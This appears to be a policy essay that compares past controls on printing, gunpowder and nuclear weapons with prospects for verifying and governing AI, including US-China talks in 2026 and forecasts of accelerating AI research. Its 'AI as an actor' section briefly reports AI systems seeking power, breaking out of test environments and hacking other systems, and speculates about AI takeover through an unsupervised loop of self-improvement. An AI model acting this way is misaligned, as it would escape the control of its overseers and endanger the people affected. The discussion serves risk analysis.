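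*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Arms Control Association, 2026), written by the organisers of a new initiative, makes a related case that governments, AI companies and security experts should shape the technology together before today's choices limit what they can do later. For example, companies are building very large data centres now, and adding monitoring equipment afterwards would mean interrupting expensive work. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) similarly favours starting early with an incomplete system, so that governments can close its gaps quickly when they need to.

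A verification regime built early may measure the wrong thing. One that could only count training operations would have trouble with models that improve by using more computation when they answer. The IAEA is an encouraging precedent, though, because it started work before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed and expanded its methods after they missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program.

### Copied models, scattered chips and trade secrets

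The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can recall a model once people in fifty countries have downloaded it, whereas inspectors can put a seal on plutonium. Governments can reply that models should be checked before release, and that copies still need chips to run. Running a model for millions of users, or running thousands of copies as researchers, takes a large data centre that inspectors could monitor. The system would not cover a hacker with a single copy. Baker and colleagues deliberately exclude small-scale computing because monitoring it would intrude on a great many ordinary users.

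Cheats could also scatter their chips. With its share of the servers and cooling, an H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 29,000 of them need about 40 megawatts and are hard to hide. Two years later, 3,200 might do the same job with less than 5 megawatts, about as much as a modest factory uses. Harack and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that developers will be able to train models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that rules would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. A chip registry would help, because even scattered chips come from a manufacturer, though it would work better for chips not yet sold than for those already in use.

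Companies fear that inspections would expose their secrets, and the nuclear precedent is helpful here. Inspectors at the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk could scan a container for a banned missile without learning how the permitted one worked. The forum post *If you can't trust then verify* asks whether inspectors could likewise separate permitted from forbidden uses of computers. An article in Lawfare argues that software may be better at this than people, because programmers can make it delete everything except the answer, while a human inspector remembers what he has seen. The non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated the idea. They all inspected the code, then ran it on data that each kept private from the others.

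But those organisations were cooperating. An intelligence service would attack the software, the chips it runs on and the people who maintain them. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but says nobody has shown this can be done for a whole system facing a hostile state.

Governments would also have to agree on a penalty for cheating, because good monitoring would achieve little without one. North Korea, for example, built its bomb after inspectors had caught it cheating. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) left the question of penalties to future research. Daley suggests extra inspections first, then suspending the cheat's access to the other country's markets.

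### What governments had agreed by December 2026

No international inspection regime for AI exists. The United States and China have agreed to talk and to warn each other of accidents, but neither has accepted a verifiable limit on its chips, data centres or training runs.

The American and Chinese delegations were mismatched when they met for AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Washington sent technical experts, while the Chinese team included political and foreign policy officials. The two presidents agreed to try again when Donald Trump visited China in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development,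 according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*.

On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the US and China set up a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the discussion did not include controls on chip exports, so it left out the chips that a registry would count. By the end of that week Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to set up the alert channel and a regular dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the dialogue seventh.

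Some people compared the U.S.-China channel to the Cold War hotline, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it. Nearly two months later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

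Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models and to set up the direct channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would be a practical start, because two governments cannot enforce a rule about dangerous models until they measure danger the same way.

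Afterwards Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The agreement would also be very hard to check. It concerns military use of AI, where Harack and colleagues thought verification least likely to succeed, and a rival watching an attack from outside could not tell whether an officer had approved it.

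Other events that week make inspections look less likely. Euronews ran the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The two leaders plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

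## Whether the three cases support a general pattern

OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced most people to advanced AI, in November 2022. Four years later, no international body inspects AI developers. No international body inspected nuclear plants four years after Hiroshima either, so the lack of inspections is consistent with the expectation that controls follow powerful technologies. But that expectation is useful only with some idea of how long a control takes, whom it protects and how often none is established.

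### How long the controls took

| Technology | Who gained | Who lost | Control that followed | Years it took | What happened meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing, from about 1450 | Printers, reformers and the princes who backed them | The Catholic Church | Three recognised churches in the Holy Roman Empire, 1648; end of press licensing in England, 1695 | 198; 245 | Religious wars, one of which killed perhaps five million people |
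| Siege cannon, from about 1400 | Rulers who could tax | Nobles, defiant towns and small states | Public armies in place of private ones, mostly by 1700; Parliament's hold over England's army, 1689 | Up to 300; 289 | At least one great power at war in about 95% of the years from 1500 to 1700 |
| Nuclear weapons, from 1945 | The United States, then eight other states | Countries with neither a bomb nor a nuclear-armed ally | Mutual deterrence, from 1949; Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970; inspections of missile sites, 1987 | 4; 25; 42 | An arms race and several close calls |

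The number of years depends heavily on where the count starts and ends.

| Technology | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | Luther's theses, 1517 | Peace of Augsburg, 1555 | 38 |
| Printing | Gutenberg, 1450 | Peace of Augsburg, 1555 | 105 |
| Printing | Gutenberg, 1450 | End of English licensing, 1695 | 245 |
| Gunpowder | Guns reach Japan, 1543 | Tokugawa rule, 1603 | 60 |
| Gunpowder | Wall-breaking cannon, 1400 | English Bill of Rights, 1689 | 289 |
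| Nuclear | First bomb, 1945 | Soviet bomb, 1949 | 4 |
| Nuclear | First bomb, 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | 25 |
| Nuclear | Discovery of fission, 1938 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | 32 |
| Nuclear | First bomb, 1945 | Missile-site inspections, 1987 | 42 |

The delay ranges from 38 to 245 years for printing and from 4 to 42 years for nuclear weapons. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, puts the nuclear delay at about 25 years by counting to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That end point makes sense for someone worried about new countries getting the bomb, but someone more worried about the superpowers' own arsenals would have to count to 1972 or 1987.

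Controls can also fail after the period these figures cover. A historian compiling them in 1600 might well have ended with the Peace of Augsburg, which had held for 45 years, but the Thirty Years' War began in 1618. In 2000 the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty seemed just as secure, but the United States withdrew from it in 2019.

The delays do seem to have shrunk from centuries to decades, and some other controls came faster still. Biologists first spliced genes from one organism into another in the early 1970s, agreed to pause the riskiest experiments in 1974, and were working under American government guidelines by 1976. Ferguson (2026) recalls in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that every American nuclear utility joined a new safety body after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. These quick responses are the best historical reason to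 hope that controls on AI will not take decades. In both cases, though, the people who had to accept the rules were few and easy to identify, and they feared public hostility if they did nothing.

Rules introduced quickly can also be ineffective. Church authorities in Germany began requiring approval of books about 30 years after Gutenberg started printing, but Luther's works still spread across the country. The EU started enforcing its rules on general-purpose AI models less than four years after ChatGPT appeared, but it is too early to know whether those rules will restrain anyone.

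### Three successes chosen in hindsight

Printing, gunpowder and nuclear weapons cannot show how often controls follow power asymmetries, because people tend to pick these cases already knowing that some control followed. Three cases chosen this way would all be successes whether controls follow 90% of power asymmetries or only 10%.

Even three cases drawn at random would be weak evidence for a general pattern. If controls followed half of all power asymmetries, there would be a one in eight chance that they followed in all three cases. If controls followed only 37% of them, the chance would still be about one in twenty.

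The claim is also hard to refute. Makrehchi says that disruptive shifts "eventually" became governable but sets no deadline, so no delay could prove the claim wrong. "Governable" is vague too, because a treaty, a standoff between armed rivals and an absolute monarchy would all count. A stricter claim would specify a date and whom the control was supposed to protect.

Technologies chosen for other reasons have a more mixed record. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report, examines nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Encryption fits poorly with the expectation that governments will prevail. The United States classed strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export, but a free program spread over the internet from 1991, and by 2000 the government had lifted most of the restrictions. Many people are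 glad it did, since encryption protects their messages and bank accounts, but the case is still a warning that software anyone can copy is hard to control.

Some proposed controls never took effect. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2026) reviews the historian Waqar Zaidi's account of campaigns to put air power under international command. In the United Nations Charter of 1945, member states committed to negotiating agreements "as soon as possible" on forces for the Security Council to call on, but 81 years later they have concluded none.

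The past looks safer than it was because only survivors can write its history. If the Cuban missile crisis had ended in nuclear war, fewer historians would have survived to write about it, and none of them would cite deterrence as a success. Hatz reports similar worries among scholars who draw on the nuclear precedent. Toby Ord notes that nobody can rerun history to see what else might have happened, and Zaidi and Allan Dafoe warn that they are reasoning from one case with a possibly biased record.

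Other causes contributed in each of the three cases. Military stalemate pushed the German churches to coexist, and England's Parliament gained control of the army after a Dutch invasion. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make a similar argument about industrial machinery in *Power and Progress* (2023), another of the books Chesterman reviews. They argue that later generations lived better only partly because of machines, and also because workers and citizens organised, challenged the elites who decided how to use the machines, and won a share of the proceeds. In the United States, investigative journalists and trade unions built the movement that led to antitrust law and limits on campaign finance.

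On this view, a power asymmetry leads to controls only if someone on the losing side is still strong enough to demand them. Chesterman thinks journalism and unions are much weaker today, though Hollywood screenwriters did strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI.

### Peoples conquered with firearms

A musket race in early nineteenth-century New Zealand ended in a balance between armed rivals, although a conquest there in the same period did not. Hongi Hika, a leader of the Ngāpuhi people, visited England in 1820 and came home the next year with several hundred muskets. Ngāpuhi war parties then attacked tribes that had few guns or none. Over the next fifteen years or so, the other tribes bought muskets from European traders, and raiding became too dangerous to be worthwhile. By the time this balance emerged, perhaps 20,000 Māori had died, out of a population of around 100,000.

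The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, about 800 km east of New Zealand, had no time to arm themselves and had a long-standing law against killing. In 1835 about 900 Māori from two displaced tribes landed with guns, clubs and axes. They killed around 300 of some 1,700 Moriori and enslaved the rest, of whom only 101 were alive in 1862. The colonial government ended their enslavement in 1863, and New Zealand's Parliament passed a law settling their historical claims in 2021. Someone determined to find a control could count either event, which would put the lag between the invasion and the control at 28 or 186 years.

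Makrehchi's list of past upheavals includes the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492. Makrehchi says it caused massive demographic shifts but was "absorbed within evolving state and market dynamics". That is accurate for Spain, but not for the Inca and Aztec states, which ceased to exist. By most estimates, the Americas lost well over half of their people, mainly to disease.

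Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro had few guns and relied far more on local allies, steel weapons and horses, so their conquests are better evidence about power asymmetries in general than about gunpowder. In 1542 Emperor Charles V tried to control the settlers with laws against the forced labour they demanded from conquered peoples. Settlers in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy who had come to enforce the laws, and Charles withdrew one of the most important of them.

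Controls can also protect conquerors. In 1890 the European powers and several other states agreed to keep modern rifles out of most of tropical Africa. Their declared purpose was to suppress the slave trade, but the agreement also made African armies easier to defeat. At Omdurman in 1898, a British and Egyptian force with machine guns and artillery killed more than 10,000 Sudanese soldiers and lost 48 of its own, and Sudan did not become independent until 1956.

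Chesterman's example is the East India Company, which ruled much of India with a private army. After the Indian Rebellion of 1857, the British government decided it could not leave so much power in private hands, and an act of 1858 transferred the Company's territories and troops to the Crown. The transfer brought a dangerous company under control, but Indians remained under foreign rule until 1947.

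These cases refute the general claim that controls arrive in time for the people who need them, though they do not prove that AI will produce losers of this kind. The tribes that survived Hongi Hika's raids were able to buy muskets like his and had a few years to do so, whereas the Moriori had neither the access nor the time.

### Private owners and a technology with many uses

Private ownership sets AI apart from nuclear weapons more than from printing or gunpowder. Governments built the first atomic bombs and have kept the weapons under tight control. AI research began largely in universities, but in 2022 companies released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked, according to Chesterman. McNamara adds that the experts who advise on AI safety have closer ties to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists did, because most of the nuclear scientists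 worked for governments.

Like AI companies, printers and mercenary captains were private businesses, and rulers eventually regulated them. Chesterman worries that those with an interest in regulating AI lack the power to do it. Users want safer systems but have almost no influence over the companies, which could restrain themselves but would lose money by doing so. International law is poorly suited to help because its main bodies consist of states. The UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, in March 2024, only encourages companies to obey the law.

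Ferguson compares the leading American developers to the five Mafia families of *The Godfather*, fighting over a new market with no effective police. The comparison is loose, since the companies operate openly and courts can fine them. Ferguson's figures on the regulators are better evidence of weak oversight. The American government's AI standards centre had a budget of $10 million in June 2026, which Ferguson says was less than a senior researcher at a top laboratory might earn.

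AI also differs from the bomb in having many uses. A government can ban private citizens from owning plutonium without much disrupting their lives, but it could hardly do the same with software that helps people write letters and design drugs. McNamara expects governments to struggle even to agree on which dangers to tackle first.

Printing is an encouraging precedent on this point because separate controls dealt with separate problems, even though nobody ever found a single control for everything a press could do. Libel law dealt with slander, copyright with piracy, and treaties with the quarrels between churches. Vermeer likewise suggests different approaches for different kinds of AI. Risky AI that needs large resources and has physical parts to monitor may suit an international structure like the nuclear one, while AI with minimal risks may suit lighter governance like the internet's.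 For AI that is both accessible and dangerous, Vermeer suggests looking at genetic engineering.

Vermeer's advice is hard to apply because a model's abilities do not stay in one category. The ability to build complete cyberattack tools spread from one American company's restricted model to a free download in about five months. A government following the advice would have had to replace one system of control with another in that time.

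### The lags beside forecasts for AI

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

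The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the tests chosen, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's figures to bring its forecast dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, all the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts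 at virtually every task before 2028.

Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model had given a probability of under 4% for the acceleration that METR's report implied, so the group had recently been too cautious. But Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the group's best-known scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

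Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, says small differences in the estimate matter so much because the acceleration compounds if AI speeds up research and the research produces better AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, criticises this reasoning on two grounds. METR measured progress towards automating AI research, which does not show whether an automated researcher could quickly master fields where data is harder to collect. Anthropic may also have sped up partly because it gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which METR did not rule out.

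Tadepalli also doubts that AI speeds up individual researchers as much as some report. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff said they worked up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that if the gain were even sevenfold, Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to keep the latest AI instead of an older model, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a gain of only about 1.3 times, which would speed up overall progress by 10–12%. Tadepalli thinks the true figure is probably higher, but not by much.

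The technology writer Ramez Naam finds a similar gap between tests and daily work. One common measure of AI ability is how long a person would need for the tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares an extrapolation from test scores, which gives nearly 27 hours, with data from inside OpenAI, which gives about 12 minutes, 133 times less. Anthropic has not released comparable data, so it could be further ahead.

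Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a position in between. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

| Event | Date | Years after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher, in the AI Futures Project's forecast | 2027 | 5 |
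| Superintelligence, in Patel's forecast | By 2030 | Up to 8 |
| A control that takes as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 2047 | 25 |
| A control that takes as long as missile-site inspections | 2064 | 42 |
| A control that takes as long as the end of English press licensing | 2267 | 245 |

The 2022 starting date is a choice, as are the other starting dates. The count could instead begin in 2012, when the methods behind today's models first clearly beat their rivals at recognising images. A control that took as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty would then arrive in 2037, which would be too late unless both forecasts are too early, the AI Futures Project's by at least ten years and Patel's by at least seven.

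Calendar years may be the wrong unit for measuring delay. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that some researchers expect a century of progress in a decade, whereas electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. If progress were ten times faster, a 25-year delay would contain 250 years' worth of progress at the old pace. The IAEA took six years, from 1991 to 1997, to revise its inspection methods after finding Iraq's secret programme, and with progress that fast the new methods would be out of date by the time they were ready.

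If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, most of this problem disappears, because legislatures and courts will have time for several attempts to control it, as they did with printing.

### AI as an actor

All the historical controls worked by influencing people. Charles V negotiated because he was losing a war, William III obeyed Parliament because he needed money, and Kennedy and Khrushchev compromised because they were afraid. Some writers argue that advanced AI will not fit this pattern because it will choose its own steps towards a goal, whereas a cannon or missile does nothing until someone fires it.

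The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose reasoning McNamara reports, points out that an AI system pursues smaller goals to complete the task it has been given. More power makes almost any task easier, so a capable system might seek power whatever its task was, even if it were neither conscious nor hostile. If its developers had also failed to give it the aims they intended, restraining the developers would no longer be enough. Deterrence would also be of little use unless somebody could work out what loss the system would try to avoid.

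Ferguson makes the point with two comparisons in which humans are the side without the technology. The first, borrowed from the historian Matthew Lowenstein, is with horses. People bred horses in huge numbers for work until engines replaced them, and the number on American farms fell from about 20 million to 1.6 million by 1974. Lowenstein expects humans to flourish only as long as more intelligent machines let them. The second comparison comes from Henry Kissinger, who feared that the Enlightenment might "go the way of the Incas" when faced with AI.

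But people design AI, own the businesses that use it and can switch it off. Horses had no such advantages over engines, so the argument must also show how people would lose them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, object to treating AI as a separate species. In a later comment, Narayanan predicts that even if AI could do every well-defined task in a job, people would still handle the vaguer work between tasks, and that this would let them keep control.

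The one exception Narayanan makes is that people could lose that control if AI systems built their successors in a closed loop, with nobody overseeing the process. Both sides therefore regard the same development as the dangerous one, which narrows their disagreement to how near it is. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz, and wants developers to pause.

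So far, the evidence that AI could resist human control is suggestive at most. Printing presses could not act on their own, but AI models have broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. However, a model can do this while carrying out a badly specified task, and doing so falls far short of resisting everyone who tries to shut it down.

Some people and organisations have escaped their employers' control. Wallenstein raised armies for Emperor Ferdinand II, grew too powerful, and began negotiating with the enemy on his own account. In 1634 Ferdinand turned some of Wallenstein's officers against him, and they killed him. The East India Company is another example. In both cases the government could find other people to do the same work. A government that relied on one AI system for its defence might have no one who could act against the system or take over its work.

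### What researchers use the analogies for

The comparison people choose for AI often determines the remedy they propose. Matthijs Maas surveyed metaphors for AI in 2023, and Hatz's examples from that survey include the invention of fire, first contact with aliens, the human brain and nuclear fission. Comparing AI to fire suggests safety rules, because fire is a tool that everyone may use with care. Such rules would not suit aliens, which are actors with purposes of their own.

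Hatz's review of 43 works suggests more modest uses for the nuclear comparison than prediction, such as supplying concepts. For example, researchers have combined the theory of arms races with that of patent races and found that spending on safety can sometimes increase the danger, because it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. This result comes from the combined model, so it does not depend on AI resembling a bomb.

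Precedents can also serve as warnings. Ord studied the Manhattan Project's secrecy and found that Soviet spies had defeated it. He concluded that AI developers should not count on keeping their lead secret and put off safety research until just before they build a powerful system, because rivals would be close behind, leaving little time. For this purpose, a nuclear policy that failed is as useful as one that succeeded, and so is finding that a successful policy would not work for AI.

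A third use is to widen the range of policies people are willing to discuss. Works that revive the 1946 idea of international control do this. Hatz also notes that AI is changing so quickly that the most relevant period of nuclear history may shift faster than scholars can publish.

Ferguson's paper shows both the value and the risk of arguing from precedent. It compares 2026 with the American atomic monopoly of 1945–49, because in June the United States had models that could hack most systems and China did not. Its contrast between the two rivals is useful. The Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up, but Ferguson thinks China should want them now, while it is behind and vulnerable. As a forecast, though, the comparison was soon out of date. The atomic monopoly lasted four years, but by September a Chinese open-weight model had roughly matched the American one at building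 cyberattack tools.

Chesterman thinks the nuclear analogy is weakest on politics. When President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology in 1953, the public knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. No AI disaster has had a comparable effect on public opinion. Chesterman fears that governments will build the necessary institutions only after the first true AI emergency, which may be too late to prevent another.

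### Would past success carry over?

There is better evidence for hope than these three cases. Governments and industries have often adapted faster than their critics expected, as biologists did in the 1970s and nuclear utilities did after 1979. They also now have permanent regulatory agencies, satellites and a century of experience with arms control treaties, none of which Leo X had when he tried to control printing. They do not have to control AI completely. English law never eliminated libel or piracy, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop every country that wanted a bomb.

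However, almost every successful control followed a series of failures. The Peace of Augsburg broke down before the Peace of Westphalia held, and the IAEA improved its inspections because it had missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Trial and error works when people survive the errors and have time to correct them. A technology that gave one side a decisive advantage within a year might allow only one attempt, however many earlier controls had succeeded.

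Makrehchi, who makes the hopeful case, accepts that it could fail and proposes five tests for recognising when it has:

- whether simple models still predict how AI's abilities grow
- whether AI systems improve themselves without human oversight
- whether harm grows faster than audits and other safeguards can reduce it
- whether chips, energy and data still limit progress
- whether laws, schools and labour markets can adapt within years, or have only months

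The results in late 2026 are mixed. The AI Futures Project's model failed to predict the acceleration at Anthropic, though it is more elaborate than the simple models Makrehchi has in mind. AI now contributes to its own improvement, but human researchers still direct the work. Chips and electricity remain scarce, and they still matter a great deal if Tadepalli is right about the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments.

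The forecasts also depend on what people do. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 only if nobody deliberately slows down, and its forecasters want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Biologists similarly stopped the experiments in 1974 to gain time for their guidelines. Narayanan would regulate the closed loop of AI building AI, and considers it a better target than computing power. Such a rule would have to reach a handful of companies, most of them in two countries, before any of them closed the loop.
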